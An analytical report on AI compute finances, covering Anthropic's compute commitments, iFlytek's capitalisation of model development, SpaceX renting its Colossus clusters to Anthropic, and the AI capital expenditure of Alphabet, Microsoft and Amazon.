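The amount due soonest is more useful because outsiders can use it to see growth in compute spending a year ahead. About $69.8 billion is due between October 2026 and September 2027, compared with a compute bill of about $21.7 billion in the previous 12 months. If suppliers deliver on time and Anthropic records the cost as the payments fall due, its compute spending will at least triple in a year, even without further short-term purchases. That would be in line with recent growth.

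Some of the capacity may never arrive. Commitments worth $213.8 billion, or 24% of the total, still carry termination rights or depend on conditions such as a partner obtaining finance, a building being finished or regulators giving approval. Some contracts, including one with SpaceX, can also end early after they begin. However, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a Reuters report on an earlier draft of the prospectus, which listed $518 billion in commitments. According to that report, about 80% of this amount was either non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

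Anthropic may not receive all the computing capacity it is willing to pay for, because several of its suppliers rely on borrowed money. One company, set up for the purpose, borrowed $35 billion to buy chips and rent them to Anthropic, with the chipmaker Broadcom backing most of the debt. Anthropic warns that if such financing becomes unavailable, its contracted capacity could be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered".

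The contracts also don't determine how the chips will be used. If research took 66% of the compute due in the next 12 months, as it did in the first half of 2026, it would receive $46 billion worth. At its share from a year earlier, it would receive $36 billion. Strong customer demand would lower research's share, while weak demand would free chips for research but reduce the revenue that pays for them. Amodei has said that overestimating demand growth by a single year could bankrupt the company.

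Commitments are an even worse guide to growth. Anthropic's purchase commitments, excluding leases, rose nearly sixfold, from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $314 billion nine months later, while its quarterly compute bill a little more than tripled. The total jumps whenever a company signs a long contract, then falls as suppliers deliver. A developer whose only contract was for $100 billion over five years would report commitments shrinking by $20 billion a year, even though its compute use stayed constant.

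## iFlytek and the choice between expensing and capitalising model development

US accounting rules lead AI developers to expense most research costs in the year they arise, so the research expense of OpenAI or Anthropic can roughly measure what the company spent on research. iFlytek, a Chinese company that sells speech software, AI tablets for schoolchildren and the Spark language models, instead records more than two-fifths of its development spending as an asset. In 2024 it spent 4.58 billion yuan (about $640 million) on research and development but reported an expense of 3.89 billion yuan, about a third of which was for earlier work.

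### From spending to expense at iFlytek

The company's filings give enough detail to connect the two figures. The table uses *2024 年年度报告全文* (2025) and *2025年年度报告全文* (2026), the annual reports that iFlytek files under its Chinese name, 科大讯飞.

| Billions of yuan | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development spending | 3.84 | 4.58 | 5.36 |
| Capitalised | 1.60 | 2.00 | 2.28 |
| Charged at once | 2.23 | 2.58 | 3.08 |
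| Amortisation of earlier work | 1.25 | 1.31 | 1.36 |
| **Research and development expense** | **3.48** | **3.89** | **4.44** |

The amortisation row is the expense minus the spending that iFlytek expensed immediately. It matches the amortisation that iFlytek reported within its research expense almost exactly in 2023 and to within 2% in 2024. From 2023 to 2025, spending rose 40% but the expense rose only 28%, so a forecaster who relied on the expense would have underestimated both the level of spending and its growth.

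The 2024 report also includes a note that puts total research expenditure at 5.89 billion yuan, 29% more than iFlytek spent that year. The total is too high because it adds the year's capitalised spending to an expense that already includes amortisation of spending capitalised in earlier years.

iFlytek's balance sheet lists capitalised work still in progress on its own line. The balance rose from 0.72 billion yuan at the end of 2022 to 2.19 billion in June 2025, according to a reply from the company's auditor, RSM China, to the Shenzhen Stock Exchange. An English machine translation of the reply mislabels units of 10,000 yuan as millions, which makes the amounts 100 times too large. In the correct units, the reply's spending and expense figures for 2024 match the annual report.

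By the end of 2025 the balance had fallen back to 1.69 billion yuan, even though iFlytek spent 24% more in the second half of that year than in the first. It fell because the company finished projects and moved about 2.2 billion yuan out of the balance during the year. Most of that presumably went to intangible assets, which grew from 2.92 billion to 4.10 billion yuan. The balance therefore depends as much on when projects end as on how much the company invests.

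SparkDesk, a chatbot built on the Spark model, shows how capitalising costs delays the expense. iFlytek began capitalising the chatbot's development costs on 1 January 2024 and expected to finish it on 31 January 2025. At the end of 2024, all 110 million yuan capitalised was still classed as development in progress, so none of it had reached the income statement.

Little of what iFlytek capitalised in 2024 was the cost of computing hardware. Staff pay made up 74% of the capitalised amount, outsourced services 11% and depreciation of equipment 2%. These shares come from comparing the total for each type of cost with the part that iFlytek expensed. If iFlytek trains Spark mostly on chips it owns, it expensed nearly all of the cost of that compute immediately.

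Much of that time went into products rather than models. The largest project named in 2025 was a homework-tutoring module for the company's tablets, at 242 million yuan. Two-thirds of the 2024 amount is listed under "other projects", and iFlytek gives no total for training Spark in either report.

The accounting treatment determined whether iFlytek made a profit in 2024. It reported a pre-tax profit of 229 million yuan. Had it always expensed all its research and development spending, its research expense would have been 689 million yuan higher and it would have lost about 460 million. In 2018 China's securities regulator asked whether iFlytek could capitalise the research costs in a planned share sale of 3.6 billion yuan, according to 华普天健会计师事务所's *关于科大讯飞股份有限公司非公开发行股票申请文件反馈意见中相关财务问题的核查意见* (2018). In 2025 the Shenzhen exchange asked about the growing balance of unfinished work. The auditor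 gave an unqualified opinion on the 2024 accounts, according to 科大讯飞's *2024 年年度财务报告* (2025).

### When a company may capitalise

The international standard on intangible assets, IAS 38, makes companies expense research. They must capitalise development once they can show that

- finishing the asset is technically feasible
- they intend to finish it
- they are able to use or sell it
- it will probably bring economic benefits
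- they have the resources to finish it
- they can measure its cost reliably.

The Chinese standard sets nearly the same conditions. Neither standard gives companies a free choice, but feasibility and future benefits are matters of judgment. iFlytek gives the same reasons, word for word, for all 22 projects it names in 2024: a clear breakdown of costs, a revenue forecast, commercial prospects and technical feasibility. These reasons are easy to defend for a new version of a tablet but harder for a new base model, because the developer doesn't know how good the model will be until training is well advanced.

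US rules are stricter, and they depend on how customers get the software.

| US standard | Applies to | Capitalisation starts |
|---|---|---|
| ASC 730 | Research and development in general | Never, except for purchased assets that have another future use |
| ASC 985-20 | Software that a company sells or licenses | When the company has established technological feasibility |
| ASC 350-40, current version | Software for internal use, or that customers can only use online | When the preliminary stage is over, management has committed funds and completion is probable |
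| ASC 350-40, amended by ASU 2025-06 | The same | When management has committed funds and completion is probable, with no significant uncertainty about development |

KPMG's *Software data costs* (2026) explains that a chatbot running only on its developer's servers normally falls under ASC 350-40. Capitalisation stops when the software is substantially complete.

ASU 2025-06 takes effect for financial years beginning after 15 December 2027, though companies can adopt it early. It removes the project stages, which suited software that teams planned in full before writing it. It also bars capitalisation while a product has novel features that the company has not yet proved through coding and testing, or while important performance requirements could still change substantially. KPMG's *Accounting for internal-use software costs* (2025) notes that companies selling online software may therefore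 expense a large part of their development costs.

A frontier training run clearly involves that uncertainty, because the developer has spent most of the money by the time tests show that the model works. A company that follows a published recipe has a better argument that completion is probable. The amendment doesn't specify whether a feature must be new to the company or new to the world. KPMG thinks a company can reasonably treat a feature as unproven if a rival has built it but hasn't shared the knowledge. Two developers could therefore do the same run and account for it differently.

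Even a generous reading of the capitalisation rules would leave most research compute expensed. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on research compute, including $100 million on the final run. If it considers completion probable from the first day of that run, it can capitalise at most $100 million. If it reaches that view only after pre-training, it can capitalise only the remaining spending on the run, say $20 million. The $900 million spent on experiments is expensed either way. According to Crowe's *How To Account for AI Spend Under U.S. GAAP* (2026), exploratory costs remain research and development even if the project later succeeds.

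Shared compute is also hard to capitalise, because ASC 350-40 lets companies capitalise only direct costs, and KPMG generally treats cloud capacity that is not dedicated to one project as an indirect cost. Crowe would let companies capitalise the cost of chips used in production fine-tuning runs if usage logs support it, but would expense all the compute if the logs are too poor. Deloitte's *Accounting for AI Costs Associated With Internal-Use Software Development*, which deals with AI coding tools, similarly says that metered use can be a direct cost but treats a share of a fixed fee as overhead. Anthropic's single pool of compute would probably fail KPMG's test but might pass Crowe's. ASC 985-20 does allow indirect costs, so a developer that licenses its model to customers could capitalise some shared compute that a developer of an online service could not.

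The accounting for training data also depends on how a developer obtains it. A developer that licenses a dataset it can also use in other projects records an asset and amortises it, but one that pays its own staff to produce equivalent data normally expenses the cost. Switching from in-house to licensed data would therefore lower that year's research expense without any fall in investment.

For now, US developers' reported research expense is closer to what they spend on research than iFlytek's is. If a US developer started to capitalise a lot of that spending, outsiders would have trouble working out the total from its accounts. The US standard-setter considered requiring companies to show how their capitalised software costs changed over the year, and to list the cash spent on them separately, but dropped both ideas. iFlytek's filings do show how its capitalised costs changed over the year,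 which makes the reconciliation above possible.

### The same spending under two methods

Suppose a developer spends 100, 300 and 900 on training over three years and nothing in the fourth. It can expense each amount in the year it is spent, or capitalise it and spread the expense over two years, starting that year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 100 | 300 | 900 | 0 | 1,300 |
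| Expense if charged at once | 100 | 300 | 900 | 0 | 1,300 |
| Expense if spread over two years | 50 | 200 | 600 | 450 | 1,300 |

In year three, the second method charges 600, which is half of that year's 900 plus half of the previous year's 300. In year four it still charges 450, although the developer has stopped training. A forecaster with only the income statement would think training spending had fallen by a quarter, when it had actually stopped.

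While growth is steady, the distortion affects only the level. If spending multiplies by g every year, an expense spread over two years is

expense ÷ spending = (1 + 1/g) ÷ 2

When spending triples each year, the expense is two-thirds of spending and also triples. The two growth rates differ once the trend changes. If the developer had spent another 900 in year four, its expense would have risen by 50%, from 600 to 900, even though its spending had not grown. Amortisation hides such turning points, which forecasters care about most, for as long as the assumed life of the asset.

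iFlytek's method delays the expense further, because amortisation starts when a project is finished. If each year's training in the example took until the end of the year to complete, the developer would report 0, 50, 200 and 600 in the four years, and its highest expense would come in the year it spent nothing.

Capitalisation also raises EBITDA, because EBITDA excludes amortisation. A developer that expenses its training deducts the full 900 from its EBITDA in year three, while one that capitalises it never deducts any of the 900. Two companies with identical models, customers and bank balances could therefore report very different EBITDA.

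### Is training an investment or upkeep?

Spreading the cost of a model over several years makes sense only if the model keeps bringing in money. Accounting rules distinguish retraining that adds something new from retraining that keeps a product going. KPMG asks whether the retraining gives the software new abilities or just lets it continue its existing tasks with current data. Crowe would normally expense retraining that corrects declining performance, and would treat retraining for a new use as a new project.

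Spending on a new model is hard to classify when the old one works as well as it did on release but is losing customers to a competitor's better model. The replacement has new abilities, which makes it look like an investment, but the developer may have built it mainly to keep existing revenue.

Dario Amodei argued for treating model training as an investment in a 2025 interview with John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. In his illustration, a developer spends $100 million training a model in 2023. In 2024 the model earns $200 million, and the developer spends $1 billion training another. In 2025 the second model earns $2 billion, and the developer spends $10 billion on the next. Conventional accounts would show losses of $100 million, $800 million and $8 billion for the three years, although each released model has earned twice what it cost to train. In effect, Amodei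 treats each model as a separate project and sets its cost against its own revenue.

His illustration is sensitive to the cost of serving customers. At a gross margin of 50%, a model that brings in twice its training cost only breaks even. The developer's position also depends heavily on the newest model. By the end of 2025, the first two models in the example have earned $1.1 billion more than they cost to train, before serving costs, and the company has $10 billion invested in the third.

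Sceptics point to how quickly developers replace their models. A developer can't stop training and collect the profits from its last model if customers would leave within months of it falling behind. On this view, retraining is a cost of keeping customers, like a shop's rent, and should be expensed in the same year as the revenue it protects. The two sides mainly disagree about how fast revenue would fall if training stopped. There is no direct evidence, because no leading developer has stopped training.

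Epoch AI's early-2026 study of GPT-5's economics offers an indirect test. It estimated that OpenAI took in about $6 billion during the roughly four months when GPT-5 was its main model, and kept about $3 billion after paying for inference. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the release. GPT-5 therefore didn't earn back that spending before a successor replaced it.

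The shortfall looks larger in OpenAI's audited accounts. A third of the 2025 research expense is $6.4 billion, while $6 billion of revenue at that year's 43% gross margin leaves $2.6 billion in gross profit. Marketing costs would reduce the amount left over further.

That result counts against Amodei's account, but it depends on which costs belong to GPT-5. Some of the research in those four months was for later models, and some of the work behind GPT-5 was done earlier. The final run probably cost far less than $3 billion, since even GPT-4.5's run, which was probably larger, cost perhaps $390 million. GPT-5 could easily have earned back the cost of its final run without earning back the cost of the research programme that produced it. Later models also benefited from its customers and much of what OpenAI had learned, and a calculation that ends after four months leaves out the value of both.

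A second test is profit before research costs, which shows whether existing models earn anything towards the next ones. OpenAI's did not in 2025, when its cost of revenue, marketing and administration exceeded its revenue by $1.7 billion. Treating research as a long-lived asset would not have made OpenAI profitable. If it had spread its research expense for 2024 and 2025 over two years each, with nothing carried over from 2023, the 2025 research charge would have fallen from $19.2 billion to $13.5 billion and the operating loss from $20.9 billion to $15.2 billion.

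Anthropic's accounts fit Amodei's description much better. In the first half of 2026, it had $10.7 billion left after cost of revenue and marketing, equal to 85% of its total spending in all of 2025. But research and administration cost $11.4 billion in the same six months, so it still made an operating loss. A supporter of Amodei's view can treat the $10.7 billion as a large return on the previous year's much smaller research bill, but a sceptic can point to the current bill as a sign that the company must spend all it earns to stay competitive.

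A training run counts as investment in capabilities if it produces a more capable model, even if the developer only wanted to keep its customers. Merely updating a model's knowledge of the news does not count. The dispute therefore matters less for measuring this investment than for predicting what developers would do if investors withdrew. If models keep earning for years, a developer short of money could cut research sharply and live off its existing products. If customers leave within months, cutting research would soon reduce revenue, so the developer would protect its training budget for as long as it could pay for it.

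## SpaceX's training cluster and its rental to Anthropic

Companies can choose, to some extent, whether to capitalise the cost of developing a model, but the chips they buy are an asset either way. A developer that owns its data centres therefore reports two very different numbers for the same hardware. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, became such a developer in February 2026 when it acquired xAI, which makes the Grok models. SpaceX gave separate figures for its AI segment in the prospectus for its June share sale.

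| AI segment | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | $0.46 billion | $5.63 billion | $12.73 billion | $7.72 billion |
| Depreciation and amortisation | $1.18 billion | $1.68 billion | $3.57 billion | $1.49 billion |
| Power capacity at end of period | 0 | 0.3 GW | 0.8 GW | 1.0 GW |

The segment includes the social network X, and advertising brought in $1.84 billion of the segment's $3.20 billion revenue in 2025. The depreciation row also includes depreciation on X's assets. The segment had almost no AI hardware in 2023, so nearly all of that year's $1.18 billion charge must have come from X.

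### Capital expenditure and depreciation in 2025

Capital expenditure in 2025 was 3.6 times depreciation and amortisation, a difference of $9.2 billion. If X still accounted for $1.18 billion of depreciation and amortisation, about $2.4 billion related to AI hardware, and capital expenditure was more than five times that amount.

Depreciation is the better starting point for estimating how much compute went into the models of 2025, because it is closer to the cost of the chips in use that year. Capital expenditure is more useful for predicting later models, because it shows how much capacity SpaceX was adding for 2026 and later. Depreciation also continues after the spending stops, as amortisation of development costs does. It had already reached an annual rate of $6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and it would have stayed high for years even if SpaceX had stopped buying chips that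 March.

Capital expenditure doesn't exactly match deliveries either, because SpaceX counts equipment when it pays for it. At the end of 2025, the whole company had $7.1 billion of equipment on its books that it hadn't yet paid for, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. The original cost of its servers and networking equipment rose by $15.8 billion during the year, $3.1 billion more than the AI segment's capital expenditure.

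The AI segment's research and development expense rose from $1.18 billion in 2024 to $5.06 billion in 2025, a factor of 4.3, while its capital expenditure and depreciation each slightly more than doubled. Some of the rise in research and development expense was pay, since the segment's share awards went from $16 million to $1.06 billion.

### How a training cluster came to be rented out

SpaceX's main AI data centres are Colossus and Colossus II, in and near Memphis, Tennessee. In the prospectus, SpaceX called itself the first company to deploy a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster" and said it was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus II. It also disclosed that it had started renting capacity at both sites to Anthropic, a competitor.

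Anthropic had announced on 6 May that it would use all of the original Colossus, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and over 300 megawatts of power. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the final prospectus, published in June, covered about 325,000 chips across the two sites. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026. After the first three months, either company could end the agreements on 90 days' notice.

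At the full fee, each chip costs about $5.27 an hour, compared with the $1.50 to $3.00 that Denain and Wu assume for earlier training runs. Some of the chips may be newer models that do more work per hour, and the short commitment probably also raised the price. Musk said SpaceX, not Anthropic, asked for the short commitment.

SpaceX said it rented out the cluster to "monetize unused compute capacity", and that it could still reallocate the chips to its own projects and had enough capacity for its own models. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites Bloomberg's reporting and attributes the rental instead to communication delays between Colossus and SpaceX's other data centres, and to mismatched chips across the sites.

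If SpaceX had more chips than it needed, renting some out didn't take away any that Grok needed. If it couldn't get the sites to work together, some of its earlier capital expenditure had bought less training capacity than you would expect for the money. Both explanations could be true, since chips that are hard to use for a large training run are the obvious ones to rent out.

One widely quoted figure greatly understates what the hardware cost. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that an earlier draft of the prospectus put the cost of building the first two Colossus II clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, which would let SpaceX recover its investment from Anthropic's rent in under a month. But the AI segment had spent $26.5 billion by March 2026 and had 1.0 gigawatt of capacity, or about $26.5 million per megawatt. The lower figure probably covers buildings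 and power equipment but not chips. Anthropic's 325,000 chips would need roughly 450 megawatts if each used as much power as those in the original Colossus, so at the higher cost SpaceX would need nine or ten months of full rent to recover its investment, not counting running costs. This estimate is approximate because some of the $26.5 billion went to X's equipment and to capacity that was not yet running.

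### The larger contract and its exit dates

In September, CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reported that Anthropic's confidential prospectus allowed for up to $84.5 billion of spending under agreements with SpaceX's AI subsidiary. By the time Anthropic published its prospectus in October, the maximum had risen to $120.5 billion. Payments would be about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026.

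The new terms also postponed the date when either company can give notice, to January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other, so the contracts could end between April and June 2027. Seven months at the full fee, from December to June, would cost $21.7 billion, less than a fifth of the $120.5 billion maximum. A forecaster who treated the maximum as committed spending would include two years of payments that either company can cancel.

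Reports in November conflicted on whether Anthropic would keep renting from SpaceX. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) describes an unconfirmed summary of a meeting with analysts, according to which Anthropic would not extend the arrangement beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite. A week later he said Anthropic had told him it would most likely want another 10 gigawatts. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* notes that Anthropic has not announced such an agreement. Infobae found no report that either company had given notice.

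SpaceX has meanwhile sped up its building. Its AI segment, now called Super Intelligence, spent $15.8 billion on capital expenditure in the second quarter of 2026 (S&P Global, 2026) and $16.4 billion in the third (EconoTimes, *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex*, 2026). The total for the first nine months of the year was $40 billion, more than twice what the segment spent in the previous three years combined. Capacity reached 1.7 gigawatts at the end of September, and SpaceX expected 2.5 to 3 gigawatts by the end of the year.

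Estimates of SpaceX's upcoming spending differ by about a factor of two. KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* reports that SpaceX expects company-wide capital expenditure to stay near the third quarter's $19.6 billion. Free Press Journal's *SpaceX Q3 Revenue Soars 161% To $14.58 Billion* gives $35 billion to $40 billion for the fourth quarter alone. The reports would agree if the larger range covered the whole second half of the year.

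The segment's losses were a poor guide to its investment. It lost $2.47 billion in the first quarter and $1.26 billion in the second, then made an operating profit of $431 million in the third, as rental income grew. Over the same period, its quarterly capital expenditure more than doubled.

### Capital expenditure as an option

At the end of 2025, a forecaster could reasonably have treated the segment's $18.8 billion of capital expenditure since 2023 as investment in Grok, apart from whatever X needed. Five months later, SpaceX was renting out a large part of the hardware, so that total no longer showed how much SpaceX was investing in its own models.

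A company that buys chips can use them for research, but it can also serve customers with them, rent them out or leave them idle, and it can change its mind after it has paid. SpaceX gave up part of its option to use its chips for research when it signed the contracts. Under the October terms, it can't get the rented chips back before spring 2027 unless Anthropic agrees.

Taking back all the rented chips would also cost SpaceX $3.1 billion a month in lost rent, or about $37 billion a year. That is more than seven times the AI segment's research and development expense in 2025. SpaceX could still do so if it thought a better Grok model was worth more than the rent, or if Anthropic left and no other tenant would pay a similar price. It told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in June that it could easily find other customers for the capacity or use it for its own models.

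The option also loses value as the chips age. At the rate Cottier and colleagues estimated, chips rented out in May 2026 would be worth about 37% as much when SpaceX took them back in May 2029. SpaceX would have the same number of chips, but they would provide a much smaller share of the compute needed for a frontier model.

SpaceX's income statement should show the shift from research to rental better than its capital expenditure does. When SpaceX rents out a chip it had used for research, the chip's depreciation should move from research and development expense to cost of revenue. The segment's total depreciation would stay the same, so a forecaster needs to know how SpaceX divides it between the two.

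### Counting the same chips twice

Renting also complicates adding up spending across companies. Suppose an owner buys chips for $10 billion and expects them to last five years, so it records $2 billion of depreciation a year. It then rents them all to another developer for $3 billion a year, including $1 billion of profit. The table excludes electricity and other running costs.

| Share of chips rented out | Owner's purchase plus first year's rent | Owner's depreciation on chips it keeps | Tenant's rent | Yearly cost to the chips' users |
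|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 billion | $2 billion | 0 | $2 billion |
| Half | $11.5 billion | $1 billion | $1.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| All | $13 billion | 0 | $3 billion | $3 billion |

If the owner rents out every chip, adding its capital expenditure to the tenant's compute bill gives $13 billion in the first year and $25 billion over five years, although the hardware cost only $10 billion. The sum is also a poor measure of growth, because it falls to $3 billion in the second year while the chips do the same work.

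A forecaster can avoid this by adding up either what owners paid for chips or what it cost developers to use them, but not both. Owners' purchases show how much hardware the industry is adding, while developers' costs show who is using it. But in the table, developers' costs rise by half when the owner rents out all its chips, because the tenant pays the owner's profit as well as the cost of the hardware. Counting chips or operations instead of dollars avoids that problem.

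SpaceX's AI capital expenditure and Anthropic's compute bill totaled $26.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026. An unnamed "Customer B" accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue that quarter, or about $5.0 billion. Bloomberg, citing a person familiar with the matter, identified the customer as Anthropic. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that Anthropic also reported $5.0 billion of short-term compute for the quarter, though neither company's filing connects the two amounts. About half of Anthropic's bill therefore probably went to SpaceX.

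Subtracting that $5.0 billion would not fully correct the total. SpaceX bought many of the rented chips in earlier quarters, so most of the double counting appears only when a forecaster adds up several years of spending and includes both the purchases in 2024 and 2025 and the rent from 2026 onwards. The chips Anthropic rents from Amazon and Google raise the same problem.

### Rented chips can still train frontier models

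A forecaster studying the whole industry could argue that it hardly matters which company uses the chips, because Anthropic also trains frontier models. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. Suppose SpaceX would have used 80% of the 325,000 chips for research and Anthropic uses 66%. The rental then reduces SpaceX's research use of those chips from 260,000 to zero, but it reduces the industry's by only about 18%, to 214,500. If SpaceX would have left the chips idle, the rental increases the industry's research compute.

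This is a good argument for using industry totals, but the 66% is an average across all of Anthropic's compute and may not apply to the chips it added. Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois* notes that Anthropic presented the original deal as a way to give paying Claude subscribers more capacity. Because Anthropic runs all its chips as one pool, the effect on research depends on what it would have done without the rental. If it would have moved chips from research to subscribers, the rental let it keep those chips on research. If it would have turned customers away, most of the new capacity went to inference and the industry's research compute grew little.

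Renting out computing capacity may also affect SpaceX differently now than in May, when the company described that capacity as unused. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Musk has sidelined internal projects such as Grok Imagine, SpaceX's image and video generator, and warned engineers that they could be fired for wasting chips. If tenants are now competing with SpaceX's own developers for chips, further rentals will reduce work on Grok.

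Udinmwen also puts rental income at more than half of SpaceX's revenue, which is too high for the third quarter. SpaceX reported rental income within a line that totaled $7.02 billion, or 48% of revenue, and that also included sales of Grok and Cursor, a coding tool SpaceX had acquired.

An industry total also can't show whether moving chips between developers speeds up frontier progress. Anthropic might get more from the chips than SpaceX would have, because it has a larger research programme and stronger models to use them on, but fewer developers would be trying different approaches. To predict the best model available in 2028, a forecaster needs to know how much compute the leading developers have, as well as how much the industry has bought.

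## AI spending inside Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta together recorded about $210 billion of capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 13 times as much as SpaceX's AI segment. All four develop their own AI models, but they also use AI chips to serve cloud customers, choose advertisements and recommend videos. None publishes how much it spends on making models more capable.

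### Capital expenditure in 2026

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects most of the figures in the table. Microsoft's quarterly figures come from *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending* (Martin, 2026).

| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Growth in a year | Plan for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | 118% | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | 114% | $195–205 billion |
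| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | 30% | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | 80% | $135–145 billion |
| **Total** | **$210.2 billion** | **84%** | **$720–740 billion** |

The companies describe what the money is for but rarely say how much goes to each use. Amazon says most of its 2026 total is for AWS, its cloud division. Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026) lists frontier models at Google DeepMind, better search and advertising, cloud customers, and smaller businesses such as Waymo's robotaxis. Directions on Microsoft (2025) reported that Microsoft's list from October 2025 includes demand for its Azure cloud, its own applications, research by its product teams, and the replacement of old servers.

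The totals also depend on how spending is defined. Fitzgerald counts more than $515 billion for the first nine months of 2026, while *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), a Turkish report on the same four companies, counts $496.7 billion. Part of the gap comes from finance leases, which are long rentals accounted for much like purchases. In the June quarter, Microsoft's $41 billion of capital expenditure included $5.6 billion of finance leases, mainly for large data-centre sites.

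Quarterly changes can also be misleading. Amazon had paid $175.7 billion for property and equipment by the end of September, so its plan leaves about $44 billion for the fourth quarter, little more than half of what it spent in the third. Alphabet's plan implies an increase from $51 billion in the third quarter to between $63 billion and $73 billion in the fourth. Alphabet warns that supply, component prices and payment dates can all affect the reported figure, but these factors don't change how much research a company does.

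### Alphabet's shared research

Alphabet gives the most useful information about how it divides its chips. It expected just over half of its machine-learning compute to go to Google Cloud in 2026. The rest, just under half, covers search, advertising, consumer products and DeepMind's research. If Cloud's share includes little of Google's own research, the remaining share is a rough upper limit on the compute used for that research.

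For a plan of $200 billion, the ceiling is a little under $100 billion. It falls to about $65 billion if only servers and networking equipment are counted, which made up 65% of Alphabet's infrastructure spending in the third quarter. Both amounts assume that spending follows the same split as machine-learning compute, and Alphabet has not said whether it does. They also exclude research by Google's cloud customers, which include Anthropic.

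Alphabet reports results for three segments: Google Services, Google Cloud and Other Bets. It reports shared AI research, including work on its Gemini models, separately, under "Alphabet-level activities". According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), that category cost $9.2 billion in 2023, $10.5 billion in 2024, $16.8 billion in 2025 and $5.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

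This category may be the closest thing to a frontier laboratory's research budget in any of the four companies' accounts. But it also includes philanthropy, legal costs and some staff costs, which are unrelated to models and which Alphabet does not report separately. If those costs were a constant $3 billion a year, AI research spending would have grown 83% in 2025, compared with 60% for the whole category. Some research spending may also be missing, since Epoch AI thinks Alphabet could charge work closely tied to a product to that product's segment.

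The 2025 total was 87% of OpenAI's research and development expense for that year. Google probably bought more compute, though, because it designs many of its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI estimates that these advantages together cut the cost of an hour of computing by more than half compared with renting Nvidia chips, which would give Google more than twice as much research compute as OpenAI for the same spending.

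Alphabet's company-wide research and development expense is less helpful. It rose 42% in the last quarter of 2025, partly because an increase in Waymo's valuation led to a $2.1 billion charge for share awards, most of which Alphabet recorded as research and development.

Google's capital expenditure also excludes some of the AI hardware it produces. Google now sells systems built around its own TPU chips, and IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss, Ad Slowdown* (2026) reports that the company had to invest more in inventory to support those sales. A company counts chips it makes for sale as inventory until a customer buys them. If another developer trains a model on Google's chips, the purchase appears in the capital expenditure of that developer or its cloud provider.

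### Microsoft's research compute

Microsoft records research compute as an operating expense. On its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) attributed a 10% rise in operating expenses to R&D computing capacity, talent and data. It did not give an amount for any of the three.

The accounts do set an upper limit on research compute. Microsoft expected operating expenses of $16.8 billion to $16.9 billion in the September quarter, including all its research staff, marketing and administration, so the research compute charged to that quarter must have been well below $17 billion. It expected those expenses to grow 7–8%, or about $1.2 billion, from the year before. Research compute could have risen by more than that if Microsoft saved money elsewhere, and its headcount had fallen 2% by June.

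That limit applies to the quarter's expense, not its purchases, because companies expense most of the cost of new research servers in later quarters.

Microsoft separates short-lived assets, mainly processors, from long-lived ones such as buildings. Short-lived assets made up about half of its capital expenditure in the September quarter of 2025, two-thirds in the June quarter of 2026 and, according to Yicai, three-quarters in the September quarter of 2026. Between the two September quarters, spending on them almost doubled, from about $17 billion to $34 billion, while total capital expenditure rose 30%.

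Even so, Microsoft's chip capacity grew more slowly than that. The $34 billion includes higher prices for memory and storage, and much of it pays for ordinary processors. Microsoft also began excluding more building leases from capital expenditure in July 2026, which makes the share of short-lived assets look larger. If the total had included another $5 billion of leases, the share for the September quarter would have been about two-thirds, the same as in the June quarter.

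Other companies use some of Microsoft's hardware for research. Nearly 90% of Microsoft's $214 billion in cloud revenue for the year to June 2026 came from customers other than frontier model developers. The rest, a little over $21 billion, came from developers such as OpenAI, which count it in their own compute spending. Microsoft also has a frontier programme and released its first reasoning model, MAI Thinking 1, in the June quarter, but its accounts do not show what the programme costs.

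Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results, published in October, replace its three segments with two broader ones. One of them, "Agents and Infra", combines Azure with Microsoft's office software and brought in $76.8 billion. Outsiders can still follow Azure's sales, which Microsoft now reports every quarter, but a segment's profit is a poor guide to AI research spending when the company spreads shared research costs across segments.

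### Amazon's merged expense line

AWS accounted for $51.1 billion of Amazon's third-quarter capital expenditure, by Fitzgerald's count. That is 65% of the total, although his article gives the share as 73%. His growth rates imply that the share was 79% in the previous quarter, and that spending outside AWS rose from about $11 billion to $28 billion. Some of that spending could have bought AI hardware for Amazon's own products, but the rest of the company also includes warehouses and delivery. Spending outside AWS made up about two-thirds of Amazon's total increase, so a forecaster who counted the whole increase as AI investment could be misclassifying that share.

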